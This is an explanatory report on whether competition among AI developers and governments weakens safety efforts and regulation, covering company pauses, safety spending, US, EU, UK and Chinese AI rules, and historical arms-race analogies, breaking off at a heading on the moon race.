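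UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November, 11 days before the pause was announced, and raised $81.3 billion, the most ever in a stock market listing. If shareholders demand speed above everything, they could have been expected to object to a delay so soon after the listing. But a company with that much new money can also afford six weeks more easily than a start-up that needs its next model to survive.

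There are other reasons not to see the delay as purely a sacrifice. Anthropic's smaller-scale research continued, which Amodei said would make up some of the lost time. Better security for model weights protects the company's most valuable property from theft, including by foreign governments. Amodei also argued in the same essay for federal rules that would bind his competitors, and his case is more persuasive if Anthropic has already accepted some of the burden. OpenAI's pause two months earlier may also have made the delay less risky, although Amodei didn't give that as a reason.

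The companies that paused or delayed were all American, and Chinese developers were about seven months behind at the time. This is some evidence that an American company can slow down for a few weeks despite Chinese competition. It doesn't show what the same company would do if a Chinese rival were two weeks behind, or if making a model safe took a year.

### Money, staff and compute

A single decision can make a developer look more or less careful about safety than it is. A company might pause once and then underinvest in safety for years, or weaken a written promise while hiring hundreds of safety researchers. The share of money, staff and compute that each developer spends on safety would be a better measure, but only scattered figures are available.

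Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI's new monitoring adds a compute overhead of about 20%. That is ten times the extra cost that Alexander assumed for his whole set of safety rules. If the overhead applied to everything OpenAI does, and the Institute for Progress is right that halving a developer's compute delays it by a little over three months, the monitoring would delay OpenAI by a little less than a month. OpenAI accepted this overhead while competing hard with Anthropic and Google, though it did so after a serious incident.

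During its delay, Anthropic moved dozens of engineers from improving its models' capabilities to compliance, safety, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 other employees, according to UA.News. This is a real shift of resources, but outsiders cannot tell whether safety's share is large or small without knowing how many people work on capabilities and safety in total.

Neither figure shows how safety investment changes when a rival gets closer. To test the sceptics' claim properly, researchers would need the same numbers from several companies over several years. They could then see whether safety's share fell after a competitor's major release, and whether Chinese releases had a different effect from American ones. Comparable figures for Chinese developers are even harder to find.

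### How Chinese developers compare

Independent ratings partly fill this gap. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against extreme risks from AI, grades companies in its AI Safety Index. One part of the index covers preparation for systems that match or exceed human abilities, including each company's strategy, internal monitoring and safety research. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, reproduce the grades from summer 2025, which include these:

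| Developer | Country | Grade | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | D | 1.0 |
| Google DeepMind | United States and Britain | D− | 0.77 |
| Meta | United States | F | 0.33 |
| xAI | United States | F | 0.23 |
| Zhipu AI | China | F | 0 |
| DeepSeek | China | F | 0 |

The two Chinese companies did worst, but no company did well. Meta and xAI scored closer to the Chinese companies than to Anthropic, so a developer's nationality is a poor guide to how well it prepares. All four American developers faced the same Chinese competition, yet their scores differed widely. The differences must come from something else, such as their leaders' beliefs, their customers or their funding.

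The grades probably understate what Chinese developers do. An outside rater can credit only work it can see, so a company that tests its models but publishes little will score badly. Chinese developers must also submit their models for government review before release, although that review is not designed mainly for the extreme risks this part of the index covers. Two companies are also a small sample, and the grades are more than a year old.

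DeepSeek's zero also doesn't show why it published so little. The company may have neglected safety because it was trying to catch up with American rivals, which would support the sceptics. It may have had too few staff, or its managers may have thought that models several months behind the best ones posed little extra danger. The last explanation would be weaker if the gap closed, because a Chinese developer at the frontier could no longer rely on American companies to encounter new dangers first.

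## Whether governments are deregulating against each other

A government can bind all developers to the same rules so that none can get ahead by neglecting safety. Sceptics fear that governments won't do this because they are competing too, and each expects that strict rules at home would help its rivals.

Governments are in a deregulatory race if they loosen their rules because they are competing with each other. In a safety race among companies, developers cut their own precautions, which they can do even if the law doesn't change. Governments also deregulate for domestic reasons, such as lobbying, a promise to voters or a general dislike of regulation. The reason matters for policy because an agreement with China could end a race, but it wouldn't persuade a government that opposes regulation anyway.

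A deregulatory race also requires at least two governments to loosen their rules. If only one does, it has deregulated unilaterally, even if it cites competition as the reason.

### When competition between governments goes wrong

Competition between governments can do good. In 1956 the economist Charles Tiebout described how towns compete for residents. If people can move freely, they settle where the mix of taxes and services suits them best, and badly run towns lose residents. Tiebout assumed that one town's choices don't affect its neighbours. That assumption fails for dangerous AI, because a model released under one country's lax rules can do damage in another.

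American company law is the best-known test of the idea. A company can incorporate in any state, wherever it does business, and most of the largest choose Delaware, which earns a good part of its budget from their fees. In 1974 the law professor William Cary argued that Delaware had attracted companies by favouring managers over shareholders, in a "race for the bottom". Ralph Winter replied in 1977 that investors pay less for shares in a company whose state law serves them badly, so managers who need to raise money have a reason to choose a state whose law serves investors well. Winter's argument works only if the people a bad law hurts can protect themselves by paying less. Most victims of an AI accident couldn't do that, because they would have no contract with the developer.

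A small example shows when the race starts. Suppose each of two governments values a safety rule at 3, and a government that keeps the rule alone loses business worth 5 to the other. One government's payoffs are then:

| | Rival keeps the rule | Rival drops the rule |
|---|---|---|
| **Keeps the rule** | 3 | −2 |
| **Drops the rule** | 5 | 0 |

Each government does better by dropping the rule, whatever the other does, so both drop it and get 0, when they could have had 3 each by keeping it. If only 2 units of business would move, a government that keeps the rule gets 3 if the other keeps it and 1 if the other drops it. Dropping the rule would get it 2 or 0, so both keep it. A race to the bottom therefore needs companies or customers that can move, rules costly enough to make them move, and governments that respond to each other.

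AI companies are only partly mobile. OpenAI is unlikely to move to Shenzhen to escape American regulators, so the United States risks losing customers and technical progress to China rather than whole companies. Moving between Western countries is easier. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* cites a survey in which 43% of British founders said they were considering taking their headquarters abroad, though considering a move doesn't commit them to one. Moving also doesn't exempt a company from rules that cover everyone who sells in a market, such as the European Union's AI Act. *Trust AI Regulation?* (2024), which models how users, developers and regulators influence one another, notes that companies may relocate to avoid heavy rules, but leaves competition between regulatory blocs to later research.

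Governments can keep standards low without repealing any rules. In a 1999 article on trade and pollution, which *International AI Safety Report* (2025) lists in its references, Gareth Porter asked whether countries were racing to the bottom or "stuck at the bottom". The lack of a federal AI safety law in the United States might be an example of being stuck.

### How strict rules can spread

Strict rules can also spread from one jurisdiction to another. In 1995 the political scientist David Vogel called this the California effect, after the state's limits on car exhaust. Carmakers met the limits to keep selling in such a large market, and other states then adopted the same limits. Companies that have already paid to comply may favour strict rules elsewhere, because those rules burden their competitors.

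In 2012 the law professor Anu Bradford described a similar "Brussels effect", in which companies follow EU rules worldwide because making separate versions of a product would cost more. Apple, for example, switched to USB-C chargers everywhere after the EU required them. The effect depends on a market too large to abandon and a product that is hard to split into regional versions.

A developer can make a chatbot answer differently in Germany and the United States, but it trains the underlying model once, at great expense. Rules about training and testing should therefore spread across borders more easily than rules about what a chatbot may say.

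In *AI regulation* (2025), Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold treat regulation as a game between governments and companies. A government decides whether to regulate, companies comply or evade, and the government then tolerates the evasion or enforces its rules more strictly. Finally, companies can leave the market. Meta and Apple, for instance, have delayed or avoided launching new models in Europe, citing legal uncertainty. When several governments are involved, each has to weigh the risk that companies will exploit differences between national rules and the risk that those differences will force companies to build a separate product for every country.

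Lancieri and colleagues expect governments to act independently on matters they consider strategic, such as data and compute, and to cooperate only where they benefit. They think a Brussels effect for AI is unlikely in the short to medium term. They interpret President Trump's deregulatory order of January 2025 as a possible invitation for companies to move to America. But they expect China to respond with tighter control over data and models, which is the opposite of what a deregulatory race would produce.

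### Abiri's three premises

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Gilad Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, tests the argument for dropping rules on its own terms. He calls the policy the "Regulation Sacrifice" and says it makes sense only if three premises hold.

One is that a short period of fast, unregulated development produces a lasting lead. Abiri disputes this with a ranking based on users' votes, in which the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. Such percentages understate the gap between the two countries, but the American lead is also short when measured in months, so his conclusion doesn't depend on them.

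Another premise is that rules slow developers enough to matter. Abiri disputes this, mostly with examples from other fields. IBM said that adopting common standards for tracking data cut the time it needed to clear data for use by about 60%. British financial companies that tested products under a regulator's supervision received authorisation 40% faster than usual. In the United States, the median review time for new drugs fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 months after Congress reformed the process.

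These examples show that well-designed regulation can be faster than badly designed regulation, but not that it is faster than no regulation, since a drug company with no regulator wouldn't wait 9.9 months. IBM was also reporting on its own project, and the British scheme may have attracted unusually good companies. Abiri also offers, as early evidence about AI, a survey about digital assets in which 57% of institutional investors said clear rules would do most to help that market grow.

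Abiri concedes that bad rules slow companies down. The Dodd-Frank Act, passed after the 2008 financial crisis, added more than $50 billion a year to banks' costs, and many small banks stopped offering some mortgages and credit lines. Direct estimates of how much AI rules would shorten the American lead range from a few days for disclosure and testing to several months for limits on compute. For the lighter rules, these estimates support Abiri's argument better than his analogies do.

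Abiri also disputes the remaining premise, that arriving first without safeguards makes a country safer. He thinks it makes the country less safe, because deregulation removes the tools that limit harm: labels that show where an image came from, screening of orders for synthetic DNA, and tests of a model before release. However, his point about how fast AI spreads weakens part of this argument. If foreign open-weight models soon match American ones, criminals can use those instead, and rules on American developers only delay the harm. Rules on DNA sellers and social media platforms remain more effective, because they apply whichever model the criminal used.

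Abiri believes the policy persists mainly because it suits companies and politicians. In submissions to the White House in March 2025, Google asked the federal government to override state laws on frontier models, and OpenAI warned that state rules could undermine national security.

### The risk of regulating too early

Abiri's argument is weaker against people who oppose early AI rules for reasons unrelated to China. The R Street Institute, a free-market American think tank, warns of regulatory capture, in which an industry steers regulation to its own advantage. R Street's *The political economy of artificial intelligence* explains that even well-meaning lawmakers can let this happen, because they know little about AI and turn for help to the companies they want to regulate. The resulting rules may suit OpenAI or Google, which can afford large compliance departments, and shut out newcomers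 that can't.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds that Americans distrust monopolies in almost every area, yet assume that the government must have a monopoly on regulation. This argument extends Tiebout's case for competition to regulators.

Early rules can also target the wrong danger. Colorado's 2024 law dealt with discrimination by AI systems. Two years later, officials in Washington were alarmed by a model that could find and exploit flaws in software around the world, a danger the Colorado law did not address.

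Lawmakers can reduce both the burden on small companies and the chance that a rule targets the wrong risk. The bill that Republican legislator Doug Fiefia introduced in Utah in 2026 put its heaviest duties on developers earning at least $500 million a year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), so small companies would have escaped them. The bill also required developers to report safety incidents within 15 days. Lawmakers don't have to predict what will go wrong to require such reports, so a reporting duty is unlikely to target the wrong risk.

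Regulatory capture can also produce weak rules or none. Lancieri and colleagues worry more about this outcome, fearing that companies will persuade governments everywhere not to regulate them. The lobbying in Washington since 2025 fits their fear better than R Street's, though some heads of AI companies have asked for binding rules.

### Washington's turn in 2025

President Biden's 2023 order on AI used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law, to make companies share safety test results with the government before releasing their most capable models. President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office in January 2025. In a new order a few days later, he promised to strengthen America's "global AI dominance" and told officials to remove policies that hindered it.

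David Sacks, then the president's AI adviser, gave the motive that a deregulatory race requires. A week after the repeal, he wrote that Biden's order had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same", and added that China obviously wouldn't. But since 2023, China had required companies to test chatbots before releasing them to the public. Eighteen months before Sacks wrote this, Sheehan (2023), in *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, had described Beijing as leading the way in AI regulation.

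But Trump would probably have repealed the order anyway. Republicans had promised to repeal it in their 2024 platform, saying it held back innovation and imposed left-wing ideas. Sacks was writing about DeepSeek's R1, which can't have caused the repeal because it came out the same day.

Biden, too, said in his farewell address that month that America, not China, must lead in AI, and he called for safeguards in the same speech. Both presidents faced the same rival, so the change of party explains the change in policy better than competition with China does.

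The AI Action Plan of July 2025, *Winning the Race*, gave competition with China as its main reason for cutting regulation. As Arbel and Tokson point out, it also called for removing references to climate change, misinformation and diversity from federal safety frameworks, though these changes have no obvious connection with China.

### The fight over state laws

Lobbyists for the ten-year ban on state AI laws argued that a patchwork of rules would slow America in its race with China, and advertisements warned against letting China "get the upper hand". The Senate still rejected the ban almost unanimously, so some senators who feared China were evidently not convinced that states must stop regulating.

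The administration then tried other routes. An executive order of December 2025 created the task force that challenges state laws in court, and cut off some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" AI laws. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome" national standard. In July the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, sought comments on a statement that federal rules could override laws like Colorado's. Broadband Breakfast notes that none of these is a statute. The privacy group EPIC argues that neither the president nor the commission can cancel a state law.

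These steps can work without a court victory. Colorado replaced its law in May 2026, before any judge had ruled on the lawsuits from the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI. In Utah, Fiefia's bill passed a House committee without opposition. The White House then wrote to the state senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed", and the bill went no further. Fiefia plans to bring it back in 2027.

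Other states have kept legislating. CCIA, a technology trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act has similar aims and takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois has restricted particular uses of AI, including therapy and discrimination in hiring. Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law in 2026 after CCIA asked him to veto it.

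California's AI rules may be spreading to other jurisdictions through something like Vogel's California effect. California's law applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and the Utah bill and the federal FRONTIER Act use the same threshold. A developer that already publishes a safety plan for California loses little if other states require one too.

Congress has also moved towards stronger rules. *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (Roll Call, 2026) describes a June House draft by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. That month, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against a three-year freeze. The FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July, would have stopped states from adding developer duties on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. In November, Trahan proposed overriding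 only weaker state laws. Lau and colleagues report that she may go ahead without Obernolte, and that her new version would require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement.

Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027. But they will have 56 seats in the Senate, where most bills need 60 votes to get past a filibuster, and Trump could veto any bill that passes. Federal inaction also has causes older than the AI race. Congress has debated a general privacy law for years without passing one, which makes it hard to blame competition with China for the lack of an AI law.

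### The turn back towards oversight

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding software flaws that the company released it only to selected partners. The treasury secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve called in the heads of Wall Street banks to warn them. The White House then prepared an order under which developers would voluntarily show their most capable models to the government before release.

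On 21 May, Trump cancelled the signing of an executive order on AI and cybersecurity hours before it was due to take place. He said America was leading China and he didn't want to do anything "to get in the way of that lead". According to Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Cancels Cybersecurity-Focused AI Executive Order Hours Before Signing* (2026), the draft would have had developers hand over models between 14 and 90 days before release.

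Trump signed a revised order on 2 June. It allows up to 30 days for testing, and Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) notes that the scheme cannot be interpreted as a licensing requirement under the order. Concern about China therefore delayed the order by 12 days and may have cut the maximum review period by 60 days. The evidence for the shorter review period is weaker because the White House never published the draft, according to CBS News' *Trump signs AI executive order to give government early look*.

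This is the best-documented case of rivalry with China weakening an American AI rule. But the rule was new, and even the weakened version subjected developers to more government scrutiny than in 2025. Alarm about a powerful AI model affected policy more than the rivalry did. The order is still much weaker than Biden's, which was compulsory.

A voluntary scheme can also win support from people who usually oppose regulation. An analyst at the libertarian Cato Institute called the order a step in the right direction, according to WTOP News' *Trump signs an executive order to vet top AI models* (2026). But he worried that its vague criteria for choosing models would let an administration punish companies it disliked.

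On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) reports that the companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The Accord is voluntary and unenforceable in court. It sets no limit on speed, so in Gan's model racing companies would go just as fast as without it.

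The Accord repeals nothing and adds some commitments, so it isn't deregulation in itself. It would become part of a deregulatory race if Congress accepted it in place of a law on the grounds that China had no such law. Trump has kept citing the rivalry to argue against international rules. But even in his Shenzhen speech against "globalist regulation", he said that AI had bad elements that needed careful management (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026).

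### Europe and Britain

The EU has loosened some rules and started enforcing others. Its AI Act of 2024 sets special requirements for high-risk systems, such as those that help choose job applicants or mark exams. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law of July 2026 delayed some of these requirements by 16 months, to December 2027, and others by 12 months, to August 2028. The same law banned AI tools for making intimate images of people without their consent. In August the European Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models that break the Act.

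The EU delayed duties on hiring software but went ahead with enforcement against the most capable models, which would have been an odd choice if it were deregulating to catch up at the frontier. The Commission's main stated reason for the delay was that the technical standards companies needed to comply weren't ready. European leaders also worry about falling behind both America and China. But Bradford, whose research Abiri cites, blames Europe's technology gap much more on shallow capital markets, harsh bankruptcy rules, restrictive immigration policy and rigid labour markets than on digital regulation.

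American pressure may have mattered more than Chinese competition. Vice President Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that excessive regulation could "kill a transformative industry", and the US government has urged its allies to regulate lightly. Diplomatic pressure differs from a deregulatory race because a government that gives in to it may still believe its stricter rules were better for its economy.

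Britain has no general AI law to repeal. The government had planned a bill on the most capable models, but The Guardian reported in February 2025 that ministers had postponed it partly to stay in line with the Trump administration. Abiri adds that they feared strict rules would scare off investment. A government update of 7 September 2026 still listed no frontier AI bill, and a week later Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive one. Britain fits Porter's phrase well, since it has repealed nothing but has hesitated to act before a competitor, in this case the United States.

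### China regulated and its companies gained ground

China has more than half a dozen binding national regulations on AI, according to *Trump’s AI Order Won’t Stymie U.S. Competition with China* (Sheehan, 2026). The early ones covered recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. The most important, from 2023, requires developers to register chatbots and test them before offering them to the public. Testers ask a model thousands of questions on subjects from subversion to age discrimination, and it must answer at least 90% of them acceptably. Developers must also screen their training data.

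The tests slowed companies at first. Baidu waited about six months for approval of its chatbot, and some companies gave up on chatbots and turned to industrial uses of AI. Later reviews were quicker, and by March 2025, 346 services had registered.

When the rules took effect, the best Chinese models were far behind and seemed likely to fall further back, but they gained ground. Sheehan thinks capital, talent and computing power matter much more than policy, and he doesn't claim that regulation caused the gains. He credits regulators with doing less damage than they might have. They wrote narrow rules quickly, reused the same tools across rules and left many details to technical standards that companies helped to draft. They also learned how the technology worked through years of meetings with developers.

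China's experience is only a partial guide for the United States. The 2023 rules cover services for the public, so a company could keep training its next model while it waited for approval. Chinese developers were also behind the leaders and could make up lost time by copying them. An American developer at the frontier might lose more from the same tests. But the rules Congress is considering are much lighter than China's, so China's experience is still good evidence that such rules needn't ruin an industry.

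Beijing has also softened rules to promote growth. The final version of the 2023 regulation dropped the draft's licensing requirement and its demand that all model output be accurate. Abiri sees this as a narrower Chinese form of the Regulation Sacrifice, though he admits that the evidence is circumstantial because Beijing doesn't debate its rules in public. Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, find that over a longer period policy swings between control and growth as leaders reassess how China compares with its rivals.

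The softening fits that pattern, since ChatGPT had just shown how far behind China was. Competition with the US may explain it, but American deregulation doesn't, because Washington was then moving towards more regulation. Biden signed his order three months later.

### Who has answered whom

The US and Chinese governments are not deregulating against each other. China has added rules since January 2025, as Lancieri and colleagues expected. They cover labelling of AI-made content, psychological harm to users and, from July 2026, services that imitate human companions. The US federal government deregulated largely alone in 2025, partly for domestic reasons and partly because officials assumed China had no rules to match. The federal government has since added voluntary checks, and many states have passed binding laws.

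The pattern among Western governments is closer to a race, though a weak one. Britain and the EU delayed rules after the US changed course. Both feared losing investment, but they also had other reasons for the delays, and the EU didn't exempt frontier developers. Little evidence so far suggests that American officials deregulated further because Europe had.

Sacks's defenders could say that he was right about the rules that matter most, those on catastrophic risk. China's pre-release tests mainly protect political control and social order, and a model could pass them and still help someone attack a power grid. If binding rules on catastrophic risk would slow American developers while Chinese developers face none, the fear of lighter Chinese rules has some basis. But that fear can't justify removing American rules on discrimination, children's safety or labelling, where China regulates as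 much or more.

Beijing could still turn this into a deregulatory race by shortening its own reviews because American developers face lighter ones. This is more likely if the new limits on rented chips make delays more harmful to Chinese companies.

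## What earlier arms and technology races show

The contest over AI is only a few years old, so nobody knows how it will end, but historians and official inquiries have examined many earlier races that are over. Those races offer evidence on whether rivalry speeds up technology, whether the feared gap between rivals existed, and how competition affects safety and regulation.

### Battleships before 1914

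In 1906 Britain completed HMS Dreadnought, a battleship faster and more heavily armed than any other. It made older battleships obsolete, including Britain's own, which let Germany compete from a nearly level start. The technology then advanced quickly. Within a decade the largest British naval guns grew from 12 inches to 15, and new battleships burned oil instead of coal.

In March 1909 the British government told Parliament that Germany might have 17 dreadnoughts by the spring of 1912. The government had planned to order four new ships that year, but after a public outcry it ordered eight. In the spring of 1912 Germany had nine. Winston Churchill, who had opposed the larger programme, later wrote that there had been no secret German dreadnoughts. By August 1914 Britain had about 29 and Germany about 17, counting battlecruisers, which were faster and had thinner armour.

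The navy's pursuit of speed also led to deaths. At the Battle of Jutland in 1916, three British battlecruisers blew up, killing more than 3,300 men. The historian Nicholas Lambert blames the way crews handled ammunition. To fire faster, they stacked explosive charges outside the magazines and left open the doors meant to stop flames from spreading. British propellant was also less stable than German propellant, so the crews' habits may not explain all three losses.

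Attempts to stop the Anglo-German naval race failed. A British minister went to Berlin in 1912 but reached no deal, and Germany did not take up Churchill's offers of a year's pause in building. Only in 1922, after a world war, did Britain, the United States, Japan, France and Italy agree to limit their battleships in the Washington Naval Treaty. Competition then moved to smaller warships, which the treaty restricted less.

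The Anglo-German naval race differs from AI competition because warships are easy to count, take years to build and do little for civilians. But in 1909 the British panicked over how fast Germany could build ships in secret, a fear that resembles the American worry about hidden Chinese progress.

### Richardson's equations

Lewis Fry Richardson, a British physicist and Quaker, began writing equations for the causes of war while serving in an ambulance unit in the First World War. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, explains the best known of them. If x and y are the arms of two countries, then

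dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

The left side of each equation is how fast a country's arms are growing. The terms ky and lx are each country's reaction to the other's arms. The terms ax and by are "fatigue", the drag from the cost of the arms a country already has. The terms g and h are standing grievances that would make a country arm even against an unarmed rival.

Suppose both countries have a reaction of 0.3, a fatigue of 0.5 and a grievance of 10, and each starts with 20 units of arms. Each country's stock at first grows by 0.3 × 20 − 0.5 × 20 + 10 = 6 units a year. Growth slows as the cost of the arms rises, and stops when each country has 50 units.

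If the reaction is 0.6 instead, each country's arms grow from 50 units, at first by 0.6 × 50 − 0.5 × 50 + 10 = 15 units a year. The growth then gets faster and faster, and each country has about 300 units after ten years. In general, arms level off if ab is larger than kl and grow without limit if it is smaller. Halving both grievances would halve the final level in the first example, but in the second each country would still have more than 200 units after ten years.

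Adding a country can also make a stable race unstable. With a reaction of 0.3, two countries stop at 50 units. But if a third country joins and each reacts that strongly to both of the others, each country's total reaction is 0.6 and the race escalates without limit.

Britain came close to following such a rule, since for years it aimed to have a fleet as large as the next two navies combined. Richardson tested his equations on the military spending of the two European alliances from 1908 to 1914 and found the accelerating growth he expected. However, Smith points out that the same growth could come from lobbying by arms makers in each country, or from both sides reacting to a third. Later attempts to fit the equations to spending data have had little success. Spending by India and Pakistan seemed to fit them from 1962 to 1997, but stopped fitting at about the time both countries tested nuclear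 weapons.

The equations also leave out the time between ordering weapons and receiving them, which *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries* (2026) adds as a delay. The delay gives governments a reason to act on forecasts of what a rival will have, and those forecasts can be wrong, as happened in 1909.

Richardson said his equations of arms races described "what people would do if they did not stop to think". They are therefore a warning about acting without thinking, not proof that escalation is inevitable. They also treat a country's build-up as a response to its rival's strength, which may be wrong for AI if American companies are mostly racing one another.

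### The missile gap

Fear of a rival sped up the development of the first nuclear weapons. The United States began work on an atomic bomb because scientists feared that Germany would get one, and built it in under four years. By the end of 1944 Allied investigators had learned that Germany was nowhere near a bomb, but the work continued. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

The best-known scare, over a "missile gap", came later. In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States, and in October it launched Sputnik, the first satellite. American politicians then began to warn of the gap. The forecasts below come from the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*, from Bird and Bird in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a history published by the CIA, and from the intelligence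 estimates themselves. Some forecasts are of missiles and others are of launchers.

| Who made the estimate, and when | Date it was for | Soviet ICBMs or launchers |
|---|---|---|
| Air Force, late 1957 | 1960 | 500 |
| CIA, late 1957 | 1960 | 100 |
| CIA, early 1960 | End of 1960 | 36 |
| Air Force, August 1960 | Mid-1961 | About 200 |
| Army and Navy, August 1960 | Mid-1961 | About 50 |
| Main official estimate, June 1961 (some agencies disagreed) | Mid-1961 | 50–100 |
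| All agencies except the Air Force, September 1961 | September 1961 | 10–25 |

The Soviet Union had deployed two intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) by the end of 1960, according to the Arms Control Association. Day's *Of myths and missiles* puts the true number during the missile gap controversy at four. The United States had its first working ICBM in September 1959, some months before the Soviet Union, and never had fewer ICBMs than the Soviets.

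Several errors inflated the estimates. Analysts had little information, so they worked out how many missiles Soviet factories could produce, and politicians treated the answer as a prediction. The Air Force, whose budget would grow most if the threat was large, gave the highest figures. The Office of the Historian's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965*, the intelligence estimate of August 1960, states that nobody had positively identified an operational launch site, but it sets out three possible Soviet programmes, with 200, 400 or 700 launchers by mid-1963. The Army's intelligence chief objected that the failure to find missiles was itself evidence, and that ignoring it led to exaggeration.

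The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the mistake by boasting that his factories turned out missiles "like sausages". He told his son that the number didn't matter so long as Americans believed in Soviet power.

John F. Kennedy made the gap a theme of his 1960 presidential campaign. Day shows that the head of the CIA briefed him on Soviet missiles that July, but in October Kennedy still said the Soviet Union would be ahead in the early 1960s. He may have believed it, because the agencies still disagreed and large areas of the Soviet Union remained unphotographed.

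Satellites and a spy inside the Soviet military settled the matter. The first successful spy satellite, in August 1960, returned more usable photographs than all 24 earlier U-2 spy plane flights. By mid-1961 officials thought their estimate of 50 to 100 launchers was "probably too high", according to a memo published by the Office of the Historian. The September estimate, *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (Office of the Historian, 1961), cut the figure to between 10 and 25, though the Air Force still insisted on about 50.

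The scare had some useful results. Bird and Bird credit the Soviet successes of 1957 with prompting new American programmes for science teaching and student aid. But the government also started or accelerated about a dozen weapons programmes at once, and by the late 1960s the United States had more than 1,000 ICBMs. The Soviet Union built faster in response to this buildup and to its humiliation over Cuba, and had overtaken America by about 1970. In a secret recording included in the JFK Library's *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy*, Kennedy's defence secretary, Robert McNamara, calls the gap a "myth" that had done great harm.

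Rendall and colleagues note that groups with privileged information and an interest in competition have exaggerated foreign threats before. They and other sceptics see the same pattern in AI, where much of the alarm comes from companies and politicians who gain from it. Sam Altman's 2017 warning about a secret Chinese AGI project fits this pattern.

Intelligence agencies can also underestimate a rival. In 1949 the CIA thought mid-1953 was the most probable date for the first Soviet atomic bomb, but the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949. The September 1961 estimate correctly warned of 250 to 300 launchers for shorter-range missiles, most of them aimed at Europe, and admitted that Soviet planners wanted more of these than analysts had supposed. The missile gap is therefore a reason to check claims about a rival rather than to assume they are false.

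A rival's capabilities are easier to check in AI in one way, because anyone can test a model once its developer has released it. Unreleased models are harder to assess, like the missile sites that analysts couldn't see.

### Windscale, Kyshtym and the test ban

Two serious accidents at plants that made material for nuclear weapons happened 11 days apart in 1957. On 29 September, a tank of radioactive waste exploded at the Mayak plant, near the Soviet town of Kyshtym. The Soviet government had built Mayak in a hurry in the 1940s to make plutonium for its first bomb, and the plant at first poured waste straight into a river. It later stored the most dangerous waste in cooled tanks. One tank's cooling system failed, nobody repaired it, and the waste dried out and heated up until it exploded.

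The fallout drifted over an area where about 270,000 people lived. The authorities moved more than 10,000 of them without telling the public why. An exiled Soviet scientist, Zhores Medvedev, described the accident in 1976, and the government admitted it only in 1989.

On 10 October 1957, workers at Windscale in north-west England found that a reactor that made plutonium for British bombs was on fire. According to the historian Lorna Arnold, the government wanted to test a hydrogen bomb before an international ban could prevent it, and hoped that success would persuade the United States to share nuclear secrets again. To meet the demand, managers used the reactor to make other bomb materials, which it was not designed to do, and changed the fuel in ways that reduced the margin of safety. The fire began after operators heated the reactor to release energy that had built up in its graphite.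 An inquiry under the physicist William Penney found that the operators had poor instruments and inadequate instructions for this procedure.

Officials poured away milk from about 500 square kilometres of farmland. The researchers John Garland and Richard Wakeford estimated in 2007 that the fire may have caused about 240 cancers. The fire would have caused more without the filters at the top of the reactor's chimneys. The physicist John Cockcroft had insisted on adding them late in construction, and engineers who thought they were a waste of money called them "Cockcroft's Folly".

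Prime Minister Harold Macmillan withheld Penney's full report because he feared it would endanger the nuclear agreement he wanted with the United States. It became public in 1988. The accident still led to safer rules in Britain, where Parliament passed a law in 1959 requiring commercial reactors to have a licence. In the Soviet Union, secrecy prevented any public pressure for such rules.

Both accidents support the sceptical reading, because managers accepted danger to produce weapons material sooner. But rivalry may not have been the only cause, since nuclear accidents also happened at power stations with no bomb deadline to meet, at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Chernobyl in 1986.

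Other events led the rivals to agree on rules. In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific was two and a half times as powerful as expected. Its fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's crew died. Public fear of fallout grew, and the nuclear powers stopped testing from 1958 until the Soviet Union resumed in 1961. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 then brought the United States and the Soviet Union close to war. The following summer, they and Britain negotiated a test-ban treaty in less than two weeks.

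The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty bans nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which governments could detect from a distance. They couldn't agree on how many inspections a ban on underground tests would need, so they left those tests legal. The treaty greatly reduced fallout, but the United States and the Soviet Union continued to develop new warheads through underground tests.

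### The moon race

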